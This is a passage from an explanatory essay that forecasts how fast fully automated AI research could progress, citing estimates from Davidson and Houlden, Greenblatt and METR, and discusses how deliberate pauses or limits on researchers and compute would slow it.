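Davidson and Houlden compare three years of progress to the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a more recent example. In late 2023, Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo or search the internet. Two years later, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an app like Slack. A year after that, AI had helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. If METR is right about the recent pace, those three calendar years contained about four ordinary years of progress.

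The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that the success rate on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The length of tasks that models can complete half the time grew more than a thousandfold, from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 to roughly 12 hours.

A fully automated company would begin from a much higher level. By Greenblatt's estimate of what each tenfold increase in effective compute adds, three years of progress would turn 200,000 AI researchers into about 5.4 million, each thinking twice as fast as before and 3.6 standard deviations more able. Greenblatt puts the gap between the median and best researchers at an AI company at about 3 standard deviations, so the new systems would exceed the best human researchers by more than those researchers exceed the median.

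That would still fall short of the highest milestones in AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate that its superintelligent AI researcher is six years of progress beyond AI systems as capable as a company's average researcher, and that its general superintelligence is about ten years beyond them. Within a year, the company in our 20x example would get close to the superintelligent AI researcher if r were 0.83, and would reach general superintelligence if r were 1.

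Greenblatt suggests another comparison, with the progress made since o3. If getting from o3 to full automation takes four years, another four years of progress should be a very big step. The AI Futures Project's newest forecasts put full automation only about two and a half years after o3, but progress during that period is faster than usual. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027 and Anthropic's recent pace is typical until then, it will be about four ordinary years of progress beyond o3. Three more ordinary years of progress would be a step three-quarters as large.

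### How would deliberate pacing change the answer?

All these estimates assume the company goes as fast as it can. Davidson and Houlden leave out any pause to check that new systems are safe or to let people understand them. AI companies are now discussing such pauses in public. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since published a five-part proposal for AI legislation and described steps towards it that Anthropic has taken on its own. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its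 models predict text after their initial training, as one way to measure progress and help pace it.

A pause would have a larger effect when r is higher, which is also when progress is more dangerous. In the 20x example with growing compute, stopping all algorithmic research for three months of the first year would reduce overall progress from 10.5 years to 8 if r is 1. If r is 0.5, the pause would reduce progress only from 2.8 years to 2.5, because the company would still make most of its progress in the first few months after starting.

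A company could also keep going with fewer resources. Under the square-root rule and Greenblatt's allowance for crowding, switching off 90% of the AI researchers would lower a multiplier of 20 only to 14, while removing 90% of the compute for experiments would lower it to about 6. Limiting experiments would therefore slow research much more than limiting the number of AI researchers, especially if labour is a poor substitute for compute.

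A complete halt to algorithmic research would matter more after full automation than it would now. At today's multiplier of about 2.4, six weeks of research at Anthropic produce what would once have taken about 14 weeks. At 20x, the same six weeks would produce more than two years' worth. But a late halt would be harder to maintain. Christiano worries that if a company built very powerful systems and then delayed using them, others could steal the systems or the methods behind them, because the leading companies' security is too weak. That is one reason Christiano wants these companies to slow down now and use the time to improve their security.
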